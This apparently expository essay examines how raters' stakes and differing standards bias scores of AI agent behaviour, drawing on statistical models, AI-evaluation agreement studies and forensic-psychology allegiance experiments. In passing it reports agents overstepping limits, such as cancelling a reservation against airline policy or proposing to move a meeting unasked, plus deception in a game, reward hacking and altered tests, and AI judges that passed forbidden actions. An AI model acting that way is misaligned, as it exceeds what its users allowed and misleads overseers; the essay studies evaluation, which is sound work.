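A study of AI scoring could tell half the raters that a developer commissioned the work and the other half that a regulator did. Assigning raters at random evens out strictness between the two groups on average, so the difference between their mean scores estimates the effect of who they think commissioned the work. Having all raters score a few recordings before they are told would help, because the researcher could then subtract each rater's starting level from their later scores.

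Another option is to keep the commission the same and vary the name on the system, so that half the raters believe an agent is X's and half believe it is Y's. This requires transcripts that don't reveal whose agent it is. It also captures any general dislike of a company, which may have nothing to do with the rater's pay or mandate. For regulators, it may be most informative to vary whether they believe their agency has already approved the system, because a harsh score would then mean reopening that decision.

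An invented stake is weaker than a real one. If raters were told only a few days earlier that a developer is the client, their careers don't depend on it, so a null result might only mean that they didn't take in the story. Researchers should at least ask the raters afterwards whom they thought they were working for. They could also avoid the deception by having a developer and a regulator each hire a randomly assigned half of a pool of experts.

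Random assignment also leaves out the effect of hiring, which may account for much of the bias. Suppose an auditor's own staff score 1.5 points higher than a developer's staff, while independent experts randomly assigned to the two sides differ by only 0.5. The remaining point would come from who works at each organisation, how it trains them, and any effects of a real stake that the artificial one failed to reproduce.

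### Statistical models of rater effects

The subtraction uses four averages and treats a step from 3 to 4 as equal to a step from 8 to 9. Real data have missing scores and uneven scales, and a strict rater who has already given a 9 has little room to go higher. Statistical models can handle these complications, but they estimate different things.

A mixed-effects model estimates the average gap between groups while it treats the individual raters and recordings as samples from larger populations. For the study of X and Y it might be

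score = overall mean + party + system + lean + rater + recording + error

where "lean" applies only when raters score their own company's system. The model estimates a single value for the lean, and it estimates how widely raters and recordings vary around their averages. If an analyst leaves out the rater term, the software will treat 500 scores from five people as 500 independent opinions and report far too much certainty.

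*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST, the US standards institute, draws a parallel distinction between a model's accuracy on one fixed set of questions and its accuracy on all similar questions. The estimate for all similar questions is more uncertain. According to NIST's *New Report*, two models can therefore differ significantly on the fixed set without differing significantly across all similar questions. Likewise, a finding about the five people who scored for a developer one week may not hold for the developer's raters in general, and a policy on conflicts of interest would need the general finding.

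*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, presents a method for analysing scores given by AI judges. It uses a model for ordered scores in which the gaps between scale points need not be equal. The model starts with a term for each rater, then adds a term for each pairing of rater and system, where favouritism would appear. Another version groups the raters by type. The paper uses human and AI as its types, but developer, auditor and regulator would work the same way. In one simulated dataset, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, which would suggest that the raters agreed no better than chance. When the researchers removed each rater's general level, alpha rose substantially, so most of the disagreement had come from differences in strictness. They had generated the data themselves, and real raters may fit the model less neatly.

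A many-facet Rasch model gives every rater a position on the same scale as the things they score. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, write it as

log [P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ − δ − α − τₖ

The left side is the log of the odds that a rater chooses category k over the one below it. For recordings of AI behaviour, θ would be how bad the behaviour was, δ how demanding the criterion is, α the rater's own threshold and τₖ the extra step needed to reach category k. A rater whose α is one unit higher has odds of choosing the higher category that are 2.7 times lower. (The name can mislead. Sachdeva and Boudol call α "severity", but when higher categories mean worse behaviour, a rater with a high α is the lenient one.)

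Rasch analysts call a lean towards a subgroup "differential rater functioning", and they look for it by adding a term for each pairing of rater and subgroup. Sachdeva and Boudol did this with nine AI models that rated social media comments for hatefulness, grouping the comments by the people they targeted. The term was statistically significant for 82 of the 126 pairings. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than their general thresholds would predict. If AI agents were grouped by the company that built them, the same term would estimate a rater's lean towards an employer.

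Fitting the model separately to a developer's raters and an auditor's can hide a steady gap between them, because a Rasch scale has no natural zero and each fit has to set its own. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), a study of scores for text summaries, used separate fits for human and AI raters, which is reasonable for comparing raters within a group but not for comparing parties. An analyst can instead fit all the raters together, or hold the comments' scores fixed at values from human raters, as Sachdeva and Boudol did in part of their study.

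Generalizability theory estimates how much each source contributes to the variation in scores, and predicts what would happen with more raters or more recordings. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applied it to 350,000 scores that AI judges gave to AI systems. With one run per score, the error in comparing systems is

error variance = V(system × item) / nᵢ + V(system × judge) / nⱼ + V(remainder) / (nᵢ × nⱼ)

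where nᵢ is the number of test items and nⱼ the number of judges. The middle term is the extent to which particular judges favour particular systems. It doesn't contain nᵢ, so extra items cannot reduce it. On one set of questions, AlpacaEval 2, a single judge would have needed 153 items to match two judges on 30. On another, MT-Bench, a single judge could not have reached the conventional reliability of 0.8 with any number of items.

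An allegiance effect would be part of that middle term, but a variance has no direction. A judge with odd personal tastes adds to it in the same way as a judge who favours an employer. Generalizability theory is therefore more useful for planning a study than for its main result. (Anand found that the limit almost vanished when judges chose between two answers instead of scoring each one. Decisions about releasing a system usually need an absolute standard, though, and "better than the other agent" isn't one.)

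### More raters or more recordings

Recordings are cheap, and it is tempting to make up for a shortage of raters by having a few people score a lot of them. For comparing parties, this hardly helps. Suppose individual raters' strictness has a standard deviation of 1.0 point, and the unexplained part of each score has a standard deviation of 1.5. If both sides score the same recordings, the differences between recordings cancel, and the standard error of the gap between the two sides' averages is

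SE = √{2 × [1.0² / n + 1.5² / (n × m)]}

for n raters a side and m recordings. Five raters a side on 100 recordings give √{2 × [0.2 + 0.0045]}, or about 0.64. Fifty a side on 20 recordings give √{2 × [0.02 + 0.00225]}, or about 0.21.

The strictness-adjusted difference does better because each rater's strictness cancels when that rater scores both companies' systems. Raters' personal preferences between the two systems don't cancel. If those have a standard deviation of 0.5 and half the recordings come from each company, the standard errors are as follows:

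| Raters a side | Recordings | Gap between sides | Strictness-adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Using ten times as many recordings barely improves the estimate of the gap when there are only five raters. With so few raters, the 95% interval would extend about 1.5 points either way, which is wide enough to hide most effects that matter.

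These figures assume that neither party has its own view of particular recordings. If auditors as a group are especially hard on false reports and developers on broken code, the choice of recordings matters more. Suppose each party's reactions to individual recordings vary in this way with a standard deviation of 0.8. Fifty raters a side on 20 recordings would then give a standard error of 0.33 instead of 0.21, while the figure for five raters on 100 recordings would hardly change. Twenty recordings are probably too few for a serious study, even with many raters.

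The spreads of 1.0, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.8 are invented, and a real study would have to estimate them first. For AI judges, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small crossed pilot with a broad set of plausible models, because the choice of judge was often the largest source of variation. A human pilot also needs a fair number of raters. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) analysed essay scores from seven AI raters but only two human ones. With only two raters, the 95% interval for the spread between raters would run from under half the estimate to about 30 times it, compared with roughly 0.7 to 1.8 times for ten raters.

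### A study of the three parties

A study that could settle the question might recruit fifty raters from each of two developers, fifty from outside auditors and fifty from regulators. The researchers should draw them at random from lists of qualified staff, since people who volunteer for a study of bias are unlikely to be typical. Few regulators employ fifty people who can read an agent's transcript, so that group would have to come from several agencies. The researchers would also record each rater's shareholdings and past employers, since a rater who changed sides last year doesn't clearly represent either side. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit.

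Adding a hundred experts with no tie to any party would make it possible to separate the effect of having a stake from the effect of being hired. Half would be randomly assigned to a commission from a developer and half to one from a regulator.

Every rater would score the same 40 recordings, 20 from each developer's agents, alone and in a random order. Most should be ambiguous, like the checkout case, because raters have little room to lean when an agent has plainly done nothing wrong. A few examples of clearly good and clearly bad behaviour would show whether the raters were paying attention. At 15 minutes per recording, the scoring would take each rater ten hours.

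Raters within each party would be randomly assigned to one of four arms, which differ in whether raters see the companies' names and whether they get a detailed rubric or only a general question about how bad the behaviour was. Blinded raters would see transcripts without names or other raters' verdicts. At the end they would guess whose agent each transcript showed, and the blinding would have failed if they guessed well.

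| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| One party scores every system higher by the same amount, with or without names | Strictness |
| Developers' raters favour their own agent only when they see the names | Allegiance |
| They favour it equally when blinded | Shared standards, or raters who recognise their agent's style |
| The real parties differ, but the randomly assigned experts do not | Hiring and training, or an artificial stake that was too weak |

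The extra arms could help explain a lean, but the study would estimate their effects much less precisely than the lean itself. On the invented spreads above, the lean between the two developers' raters would have a standard error of about 0.14 if all of them worked under the same conditions. The standard error would be about 0.28 for the difference in lean between blinded and unblinded raters, and about 0.55 for the effect of a rubric on that difference.

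The researchers would need to publish the analysis plan before anyone scores a recording, because so many comparisons are possible that one of them would probably look significant by chance. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a safety evaluation with a declared conflict of interest, registered its design and analysis plans before data collection. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* added its panel of four judges and its adjustment for strictness in response to review. The paper labels both as later additions, but they are weaker evidence than a planned test would have been.

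In his essay study, which followed a fixed plan, Sunkavalli predicted that new versions of an AI judge would change in strictness while their agreement with human scores stayed the same to within 0.02. Strictness changed in all five comparisons, but agreement also changed in four of them, so he reported the prediction as refuted under his own rule.

The plan should also specify what result would count against an allegiance effect. A non-significant difference isn't enough, because a small enough study can guarantee one. The researchers should name the smallest lean that would matter in practice and then check whether the data rule it out. Dubois and colleagues describe a common default that treats standardised effects between −0.1 and 0.1 as negligible, but a margin in scale points is easier to defend to a regulator. If half a point would matter, the 90% interval for the lean would have to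 lie entirely between −0.5 and 0.5.

With 25 unblinded raters from each developer, the interval would extend about a third of a point on either side of the estimate, so an estimated lean smaller than about 0.17 would pass. The randomly assigned experts would have to pass a similar test, and most of them would also have to remember correctly who had commissioned them. With only five raters from each developer, no estimate could pass, because the interval would be wider than the whole permitted range even with unlimited recordings.

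## How far raters of AI behaviour agree when no stake is varied

We need real figures to replace those invented spreads, and they have to come from studies in which several raters scored the same AI behaviour. Studies that did not vary what the raters stood to gain are helpful because any allegiance effect would add to the disagreement they measure.

Six studies from 2026 compared raters of AI behaviour without varying the raters' stakes. Jafari and colleagues had psychiatrists rate AI replies to messages about mental health. Pochampally asked students when an AI agent should check with its user before acting. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* compared how two people, an AI judge and automatic checks scored agents that handle customer requests. Smith, Guo and colleagues, in *Inter-Agent Influence*, paid online workers to read conversations in which one AI agent tried to win over another.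 Casey, Simeone and colleagues, in *Four Bridges*, had raters classify deception in a game between AI agents. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri to stage test conversations and had three AI judges score them.

| Study | Raters | Material | Scale | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists | 360 single replies | 1 to 5 on eight factors | ICC 0.09 to 0.30 for one rater |
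| Smith and colleagues, own reading | 2 paid annotators per transcript | 53 transcripts | yes or no on four questions | kappa 0.27 |
| Smith and colleagues, checking an AI scorer | the same | 397 findings | correct or incorrect | kappa 0.14 |
| Casey and colleagues | 3 annotators | 24 games | eight categories | alpha 0.71 |
| Pochampally | 3 students | 156 proposed actions | four responses, or two | alpha 0.44, or 0.54 |
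| *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, people | 2 annotators | 120 customer requests | yes or no on three questions | kappa 0.69, 0.48 and 0.31 |
| *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, automatic | an AI judge and the benchmark's own check | 2,160 customer requests | pass or fail | 56% |
| Slater and colleagues | 3 AI judges | about 600 transcripts | 1 to 10 | alpha 0.63 to 0.75 on behaviour, 0.15 or less on realism |

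The studies used different coefficients on different material, so the last column does not rank them. None of them gave its raters opposing interests, and the raters still disagreed a good deal.

### Raters with different standards

The psychiatrists attended a 90-minute session in which they went through the scales and practised on examples, and the scoring screen showed a description of every scale point. The reliability of a single psychiatrist's scores still fell below 0.40, the bottom of Cicchetti's "fair" band, on all eight factors. It was highest, at 0.295, for how well a reply reflected what the user had written, and lowest, at 0.087, for how clearly a reply stated the limits of an AI system.

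Similarity between the recordings may explain part of this, because an ICC falls when the items being rated are alike. The three psychiatrists' average scores were between 3.6 and 4.2 out of 5, and individual scores were typically about half a point from the panel's mean. The scores were therefore rarely far apart, but they did little to distinguish better replies from worse ones.

The psychiatrists disagreed on the factor about limits because they had different requirements for a high score. One gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not to a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The second psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training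 would have made them agree, since one would have had to give up a professional opinion.

Krippendorff's alpha for this factor was −0.203. Jafari and colleagues take the negative sign to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. It seems more likely that some psychiatrists were consistently stricter than others. If one rater gives every reply a 2 and another gives every reply a 4, alpha is close to −1, even though they never rank two replies in opposite orders. The ICC for the same factor was slightly positive, and it would have been negative if the psychiatrists had tended to rank the replies in opposite orders.

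The gap between the most lenient and the strictest psychiatrist also depended on the question. It was 1.7 points on limits and 1.2 on empathy, but only 0.4 to 0.7 on the other factors. On the two harm factors, it isn't clear which of them was stricter, because the paper describes every scale as running from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) but later treats high harm scores as a sign of more harm. Subtracting a rater's general strictness doesn't remove gaps that vary by question, so the strictest psychiatrist would still seem to favour any company whose model always reminds users that it is an AI.

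A reliability figure from one company's recordings cannot be carried over to another's. On the limits factor, scores for GPT-5's replies differed from the panel's mean by 0.92 points on average, compared with 0.76 for Grok-4's, the next highest. The psychiatrists also disagreed somewhat more about grave cases, with an average deviation of 0.60 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for replies that risked punishing ADHD behaviour. The paper's abstract describes suicide and self-harm as the most divisive category, although the deviation reported in the paper is slightly higher for replies that reinforce hallucinations.

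Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that the psychiatrists' standards partly reflected their views on whether AI should offer mental-health support at all. An organisation's hiring could select for those views.

### Acts and intentions

The evidence mostly supports the expectation that raters agree more readily about what an agent did than about what it was trying to do, with an important exception.

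Smith and colleagues asked annotators four yes-or-no questions about the agent trying to influence the other one: whether it had made a threat, gone beyond a neutral account of the facts to persuade, refused its instructions, or offered to change its proposal. The researchers told annotators that no particular answer was hoped for, and pay didn't depend on the answers. Two annotators who read the same transcript agreed best about threats, with a kappa of 0.39. On persuasion, where they had to decide when stating a case becomes advocacy, they agreed 58% of the time, with a kappa of 0.17.

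The kappas for the questions about refusing an instruction and changing an offer were 0.08 and 0.09, although both are fairly plain acts. The reason seems to be that it can be unclear what counts as even a plain act. Smith and colleagues read 48 of the cases in which annotators disagreed with an AI scorer that had answered the same questions. They attributed 12 to mistakes by the scorer and almost all the others to ambiguity in the rubric. On changed offers, for example, the scorer counted an offer made at any point in the conversation, whereas annotators stopped counting once the other agent had rejected the proposal. Both readings are reasonable, and the annotators had arrived at theirs independently of one another.

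Casey and colleagues reached an alpha of 0.71 on deception, even though it sounds harder to judge than any of these, largely because their rubric leaves out intention. In their game, four AI agents choose between four rooms, one of which is deadly, and only one agent knows which. Annotators classified that agent's conduct from its messages and moves, and ignored its private notes. They recorded that it had "lured" if it proposed the deadly room to another agent and "withheld" if it kept silent, and both counted as deceptive. Most of the remaining disagreement came from two borderline rules, on who had first suggested a plan that sent somebody to the deadly room and on whether a deceptive act still counts if the agent owns up later. The alpha is imprecise because there were only 24 games, but it is much higher than the kappas for persuasion.

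This agreement depends on a definition of deception that many people would dispute. Casey and colleagues report deceptive behaviour in 73% of 392 games, and they give the categories separately so that readers can apply a narrower definition. Only four games fell into the two categories for false statements and false offers, so an evaluator who counted just those categories would report a rate of 1%. A developer and an auditor could agree about every message in every game and still publish figures 72 percentage points apart. If a stake affected the result, it would do so through the choice of definition, before anybody scored a game.

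### The number of categories

Using fewer categories gives raters fewer ways to disagree, but it may raise agreement only modestly. In Pochampally's study, three computer-science students who had not helped to build the test read a user's instruction, some context and an action that an agent proposed to take. They chose whether the agent should act at once, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. All three agreed on 79 of the 156 scenarios, two agreed on 70, and each chose a different response on the other seven. Merging the last three responses into one raised alpha from 0.44 to 0.54.

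Agreement didn't rise further because the students had hardly used two of the four responses. The majority chose "act" in 69 scenarios, "ask for permission" in 71, and one of the other two responses in only nine. Most of the disagreement was about whether the agent needed permission, which merging categories doesn't resolve. When the agent proposed to do more than the user had asked, 53% of the students' votes still favoured acting. In one such scenario, the user asks only for a review of tomorrow's calendar conflicts and the agent proposes to move a meeting.

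Similarly, when Casey and colleagues merged eight categories into three (honest, mixed and deceptive), alpha rose only from 0.71 to 0.76. Their eight categories also produced far better agreement than Smith and colleagues' yes-or-no questions. Clear borders between categories seem to matter more than the number of categories.

The choice of rater can change a model's score a lot even when it barely changes the ranking of models. In Pochampally's study, Claude Sonnet 5's agreement score moved by up to 25 percentage points depending on which student served as the reference, while the order of the ten models stayed much the same (the rank correlations were between 0.83 and 0.98). A customer who wants the best of the ten models could accept this, but a regulator who has set a pass mark could not, because the model might pass with one rater and fail with another.

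### What the rater sees

The largest disagreement in the table is between two automatic methods that used different information. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* ran AI agents through 2,160 airline and retail requests from tau2-bench, a public test of customer-service agents. One method, the benchmark's own check, compares the final database and the agent's required actions with a stored correct answer. The other, an AI judge, read the conversation and the log of the agent's actions without the correct answer or the company's policy.

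The benchmark's check and the judge gave the same verdict on 56.2% of requests. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 requests that the check failed, and failed only 17 that the check passed. Because the judge passed nearly everything, most of the agreement would be expected by chance, and kappa is about 0.07 on these counts.

In one case, an agent cancelled a reservation at a customer's request, although the airline's policy did not allow it. The judge passed the conversation because it was polite and ended well, but the benchmark's check failed it because the database had changed. Human annotators confirmed 11 such forbidden changes in a sample of 120 requests, and the judge had passed all 11.

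Missing information explains little of this result. When the researchers gave the same judge the policy document, it still passed all 11 mishandled requests. The strongest judge they tried passed six of the 11 without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the requests that the agent had handled correctly. A developer's rater with internal documents and an outside rater with only the transcript could therefore differ widely, in either direction, even if neither had any allegiance.

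People who see the full record don't always agree either. The two human annotators had the policy, the whole conversation and the database changes, but not the verdicts of the automatic methods. Their kappa was 0.69 on whether the agent had handled the request correctly and 0.48 on whether it had been right to change the database or leave it alone. They initially agreed on whether the agent had followed the policy for 65% of requests. After they met to settle on a common criterion and scored that question again separately, agreement rose to 74%. Kappa was still only 0.31 because both now judged more requests compliant, which raised the agreement expected by chance.

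Raters sometimes lack context that nobody can supply. The psychiatrists saw only one message and one reply, with no history and no way to learn what the user did next. One of them said each rater has to picture the person receiving the reply, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do."

### Agreement among similar raters

In these studies, AI judges tended to agree with one another better than people did. Slater and colleagues studied three behaviours in coding agents: following harmful instructions, reward hacking, and giving in when a user pushes for a bad change to the code. Three models from different developers scored each transcript, with alpha between 0.63 and 0.75. In the study by Casey and colleagues, the classifications based on three AI judges' labels were unanimous in 346 of 392 games.

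Slater and colleagues' judges had an alpha of 0.15 or less when they rated how realistic the test conversations seemed. The paper attributes this to the narrow range of the scores rather than to the judges, with some justification, since the averages for most groups of transcripts were between 7.4 and 8.7 out of 10. Three judges who all give sevens and eights differ by at most one point. But an alpha that low also means that their scores give almost no information about which transcripts were more realistic, and the ratings were presumably meant to provide that information.

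Slater and colleagues collected no human scores, so their figures show only that three models agree, and the models could share a mistake. The customer-service judge and the version of it that had the policy document did share one, since both passed all 11 forbidden changes. The judge also nearly always repeated its own verdicts. Anyone who checked only whether the two versions agreed on those 11 changes would have found perfect reliability, even though both were wrong each time.

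Raters with a common interest may also agree because they share a bias. Such a bias could lead ten of a developer's employees to all score an altered test as a harmless tidy-up, or ten employees of an outside evaluator to all call it sabotage.

Poor agreement doesn't prove that the scores are wrong. Smith and colleagues' annotators matched the AI scorer on 75% of the yes-or-no questions but matched each other on only 68%. Those rates are roughly what we would expect if each annotator were right 80% of the time and the scorer 92%, with independent errors (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and 0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.75). The errors' independence is doubtful because so many of the disputes came from the rubric, but a scorer can be more accurate than the people who check it.

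In the second part of that study, annotators judged whether each of the scorer's findings was correct. Their kappa with each other was 0.14 overall and 0.01 for findings about false claims, although they agreed on 77% of the latter. The 0.01 also needs careful interpretation, because annotators accepted about 85% of the findings about false claims, so chance alone would have produced agreement on about 74.5% of them.

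### How ambiguity gives a stake room

Ambiguity leaves room for a stake to influence scores. When raters hold firm but different standards, as the psychiatrists did on the limits of AI, a stake can affect scores through the choice of rater. A developer who wanted good scores on that factor could hire the lenient psychiatrist instead of the strict one and gain 1.7 points on a five-point scale, without anyone biasing a score. Pressuring the strict psychiatrist might achieve very little, because the rule about explicit reminders leaves few borderline cases.

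When raters are unsure, a stake can influence the judgement itself. In the second case of the 100-recording example, each rater flagged 20 recordings and they disagreed on 20, ten in each direction. This is the expected result if 60 recordings were plainly innocent and the other 40 were toss-ups that each rater flagged half the time. A developer's rater who gave the agent the benefit of every doubt would flag none of the 40, while an auditor's rater who never did so would flag them all. Half of all neutral raters would have agreed with each of these verdicts, so nobody could call any particular score dishonest. If there were only ten toss-ups, the two raters could defensibly differ on at most ten recordings.

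These six studies suggest that raters have plenty of room to score the same behaviour differently. When Smith and colleagues asked about persuasion, two annotators disagreed on 42% of the transcripts, though some of that was probably carelessness. None of the studies varied a stake, so they can't show whether raters with a stake would use that room.

Low agreement also makes a small bias harder to detect. Suppose the developer's rater doesn't flag six recordings that he or she would otherwise have flagged. If the two raters agree on everything else, the disagreements split 6 to 0, and McNemar's statistic is 6, above the 3.84 needed for significance. If the six are among the 40 toss-ups, the expected split is 13 to 7 and the statistic is 1.8, well below that threshold. Since only ambiguous recordings give raters much room for bias, a study of allegiance has to include them and use many raters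 to compensate.

Numerical scores have the same problem. If all the disagreement between raters were random and the recordings were equally varied, a study with the psychiatrists' overall reliability of 0.27 would need about eight times as many scores to measure a lean as precisely as one with a reliability of 0.75. Part of the disagreement arises because some raters are stricter than others, which a crossed design can correct for, so the true multiple should be smaller.

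The three psychiatrists' overall averages had a standard deviation of 0.29 on a five-point scale, or about 0.65 when rescaled to run from 1 to 10. That is below the 1.0 assumed for raters' strictness in the planning example, though three people can give only a rough estimate. On the limits factor alone, the gap between the lenient and the strict psychiatrist would be 3.8 points on the 1-to-10 scale. A study of the three parties should probably allow strictness to vary by criterion, and its pilot should measure each criterion separately.

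## Experts outside AI who worked for one side

Experiments that vary a rater's stake come from professions outside AI, mainly forensic psychology, accounting and medicine. Forensic psychology most closely resembles the scoring of AI behaviour, because experts hired by opposing sides read the same file and score the same person on a written scale.

Most of this research concerns sex offenders in the United States. Some states can keep an offender confined after his sentence ends if a court finds him likely to offend again, and each side usually brings an expert to say how likely that is. The experts' instruments include the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) and the Static-99R. For the PCL-R, the expert judges traits such as glibness and superficial charm. The maximum score is 40, and a score of 30 or more conventionally counts as psychopathy. The Static-99R, which has a maximum score of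 12, is mostly a count of recorded facts, such as the offender's age and previous convictions.

### Opposing experts in real trials

In 2008, Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and their colleagues compared the scores that opposing experts gave on the PCL-R, a psychopathy checklist, in 23 Texas trials. Short (2024), in *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness*, reports that the two sides' averages differed by 1.03 standard deviations (d = 1.03). Prosecution experts gave offenders about 24 points on average and defence experts gave the same offenders about 18, according to Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges*. The intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure of agreement, was 0.39 between opposing experts, whereas raters in research studies usually reach 0.86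 to 0.94.

The team then examined further cases with more instruments and found absolute agreement between opposing experts of 0.42 on the PCL-R and 0.64 on the Static-99, the predecessor of the Static-99R. In Canada, Adams and Jung (2020) compared experts' Static-99R scores from 261 sentencing decisions with scores they calculated themselves, which gave them a reference point independent of both sides. Short reports that the prosecution's experts tended to give higher scores than the researchers did. The defence's experts tended to give lower scores, but there were too few of them to support a conclusion.

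Lawyers' choice of expert could produce these gaps on its own, because experts differ so much in strictness. Palo Alto University describes an analysis of 558 Texas offenders in which about 32% of the variance in PCL-R scores came from differences between the 14 evaluators. If the overall standard deviation of scores is assumed to be 7 points, the standard deviation due to evaluators' strictness is about 4 points. If prosecutors always hired from the stricter half of the evaluators and defence lawyers from the milder half, and no expert adjusted scores to favour their side, the two sides' scores would still differ by a little over six points on average, which is the gap in the Texas trials.

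Experts also choose their clients. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, points out that field studies aren't true experiments, so they can't explain why experts are partial. Neal surveyed American forensic psychologists about death-penalty cases and received 206 complete replies. By Short's account, 68% would work for the prosecution, the defence or the court, 20% would take no such case, 9% would work only for the defence and 2% only for the court. Psychologists who supported the death penalty less were more likely to accept work only from the defence, or only from the defence and the court. Raters of AI behaviour can also choose employers according to their views.

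### The same files for both sides

The randomised experiment that Murrie and Boccaccini summarised in 2014 removed both kinds of choice. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, recruited experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists by offering them two days of free training on the PCL-R and the Static-99R in exchange for agreeing to return some weeks later and score case files for pay. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that 118 people from 15 states took the training, and that 108 returned and were paid $100 a file.

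On their return, each expert spent about 15 minutes with a real lawyer, who told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. His script was only mildly partisan. For example, he told the defence experts that his office tried to help courts understand that not every sex offender poses a high risk. He also hinted at future paid work, according to the researchers' grant report, which is reproduced on the funding database Grantome. The experts then scored up to four files each, and the files were the same for everyone. The researchers discarded the scores of four experts who guessed that the client was invented. The final analysis included 99 experts, according to Short.

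On the three main files, the prosecution's experts gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average. The fourth file, which only some experts scored, described an offender so low in psychopathy that the defence's experts had little room to go lower. The table gives the range of effects for each instrument, with a conversion into the chance that a randomly chosen prosecution expert scores higher than a randomly chosen defence expert. (The conversion assumes bell-shaped scores, and 50% would mean no lean.)

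| Instrument | Difference between the sides (d) | Chance that the prosecution's expert scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| PCL-R | 0.55 to 0.85 | 65% to 73% |
| Static-99R | 0.14 to 0.42 | 54% to 62% |

Short calls the Static-99R differences non-significant, but the blog article *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013) says that one of the four was significant. The blog is probably right, because with 99 experts split evenly, a d of about 0.40 is enough for significance, and the largest d was 0.42.

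The same people scored the same files with each instrument after the same training, so the weaker effect on the Static-99R probably comes from the instrument. Because the Static-99R is scored by counting facts, this suggests that an evaluator's stake would have less influence on an AI rubric built from checkable facts. But the experts still disagreed when counting facts, and their Static-99R scores on one file ranged from 2 to 10.

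Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that the prosecution's expert scored more than six points above the defence's expert in 29% of all possible pairings, when normal variation should produce such a gap in fewer than 3%. This comparison overstates the effect of allegiance, because the 3% figure is based on the instrument's usual measurement error, and these experts varied far more than that within each side. On one file, the prosecution's own experts gave scores from about 12 to 35. An average gap of three points between the sides, with a d of 0.55 to 0.85, implies a standard deviation of about 3.5 to 5.5 points within each side. With that much spread, the prosecution's expert would have scored more than six points higher in roughly 11% to 22% of pairings even without any allegiance effect. Allegiance therefore seems to have raised the figure by half or more, and perhaps doubled it.

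### What the experiment leaves open

Every expert worked for the prosecution or the defence, and none for the court, so nobody can tell whether working for the prosecution raised scores, working for the defence lowered them, or both.

The design also can't identify which experts were biased, because each expert scored for only one side. A prosecution expert who gave a low score may be a lenient scorer who would have scored even lower for the defence. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* notes that not every expert showed biased scoring, and the two sides' scores did overlap a great deal. But an average shift of three points could come from all the experts moving by three points or from half of them moving by six. The researchers looked for traits that made experts susceptible, such as experience or attitudes to sex offenders,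 and found none, which isn't surprising if they had no measure of each expert's bias.

The gap was three points in the experiment and six in the field. Lawyers' selection of experts may account for the difference, but the experiment may also have influenced experts less than real cases do. The researchers raise this second possibility themselves, noting that experts in real cases deal with a lawyer for weeks or months, and can interview the offender and choose which other sources to consult, whereas everyone in the experiment read one fixed file. A stored transcript of an AI agent is also a fixed file, so in this respect the experiment may be a better guide to AI scoring than real trials are.

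Both sides paid the experts the same fee. The two groups differed in who their client was, what the lawyer said in a short speech, and which office might offer them more work. Any of these could have moved the scores, so the result is better described as an effect of working for a side than of being paid.

Bias towards one side can also enter after scoring, when experts interpret the score. To turn a Static-99R score into a probability of reoffending, an expert has to compare it with one of several reference groups. For *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases* (2015), Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues surveyed 109 evaluators about these choices. According to Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation*, defence evaluators tended to prefer five-year reoffending rates from routine samples, while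 prosecution evaluators tended to prefer ten-year rates from high-risk samples. Defence evaluators were also more in favour of confidence intervals. Two experts could therefore agree on a score of 5 and still give a jury very different impressions. The survey asked evaluators which side they usually worked for and did not assign them to one, so it has the same selection problem as the field studies.

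Evaluators from state agencies resembled the prosecution's evaluators more than the defence's, and more often said that the reference group was hard to choose. If government employment made people neutral, they should have fallen between the two sides, although the midpoint is hard to identify when the correct reference group is in dispute.

### Later experiments and mixed results

Nobody seems to have directly replicated the 2013 experiment. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that a follow-up would be hard, because forensic experts would no longer believe anything his team told them. Other researchers have varied which side the evaluator worked for in other kinds of case, with less clear results.

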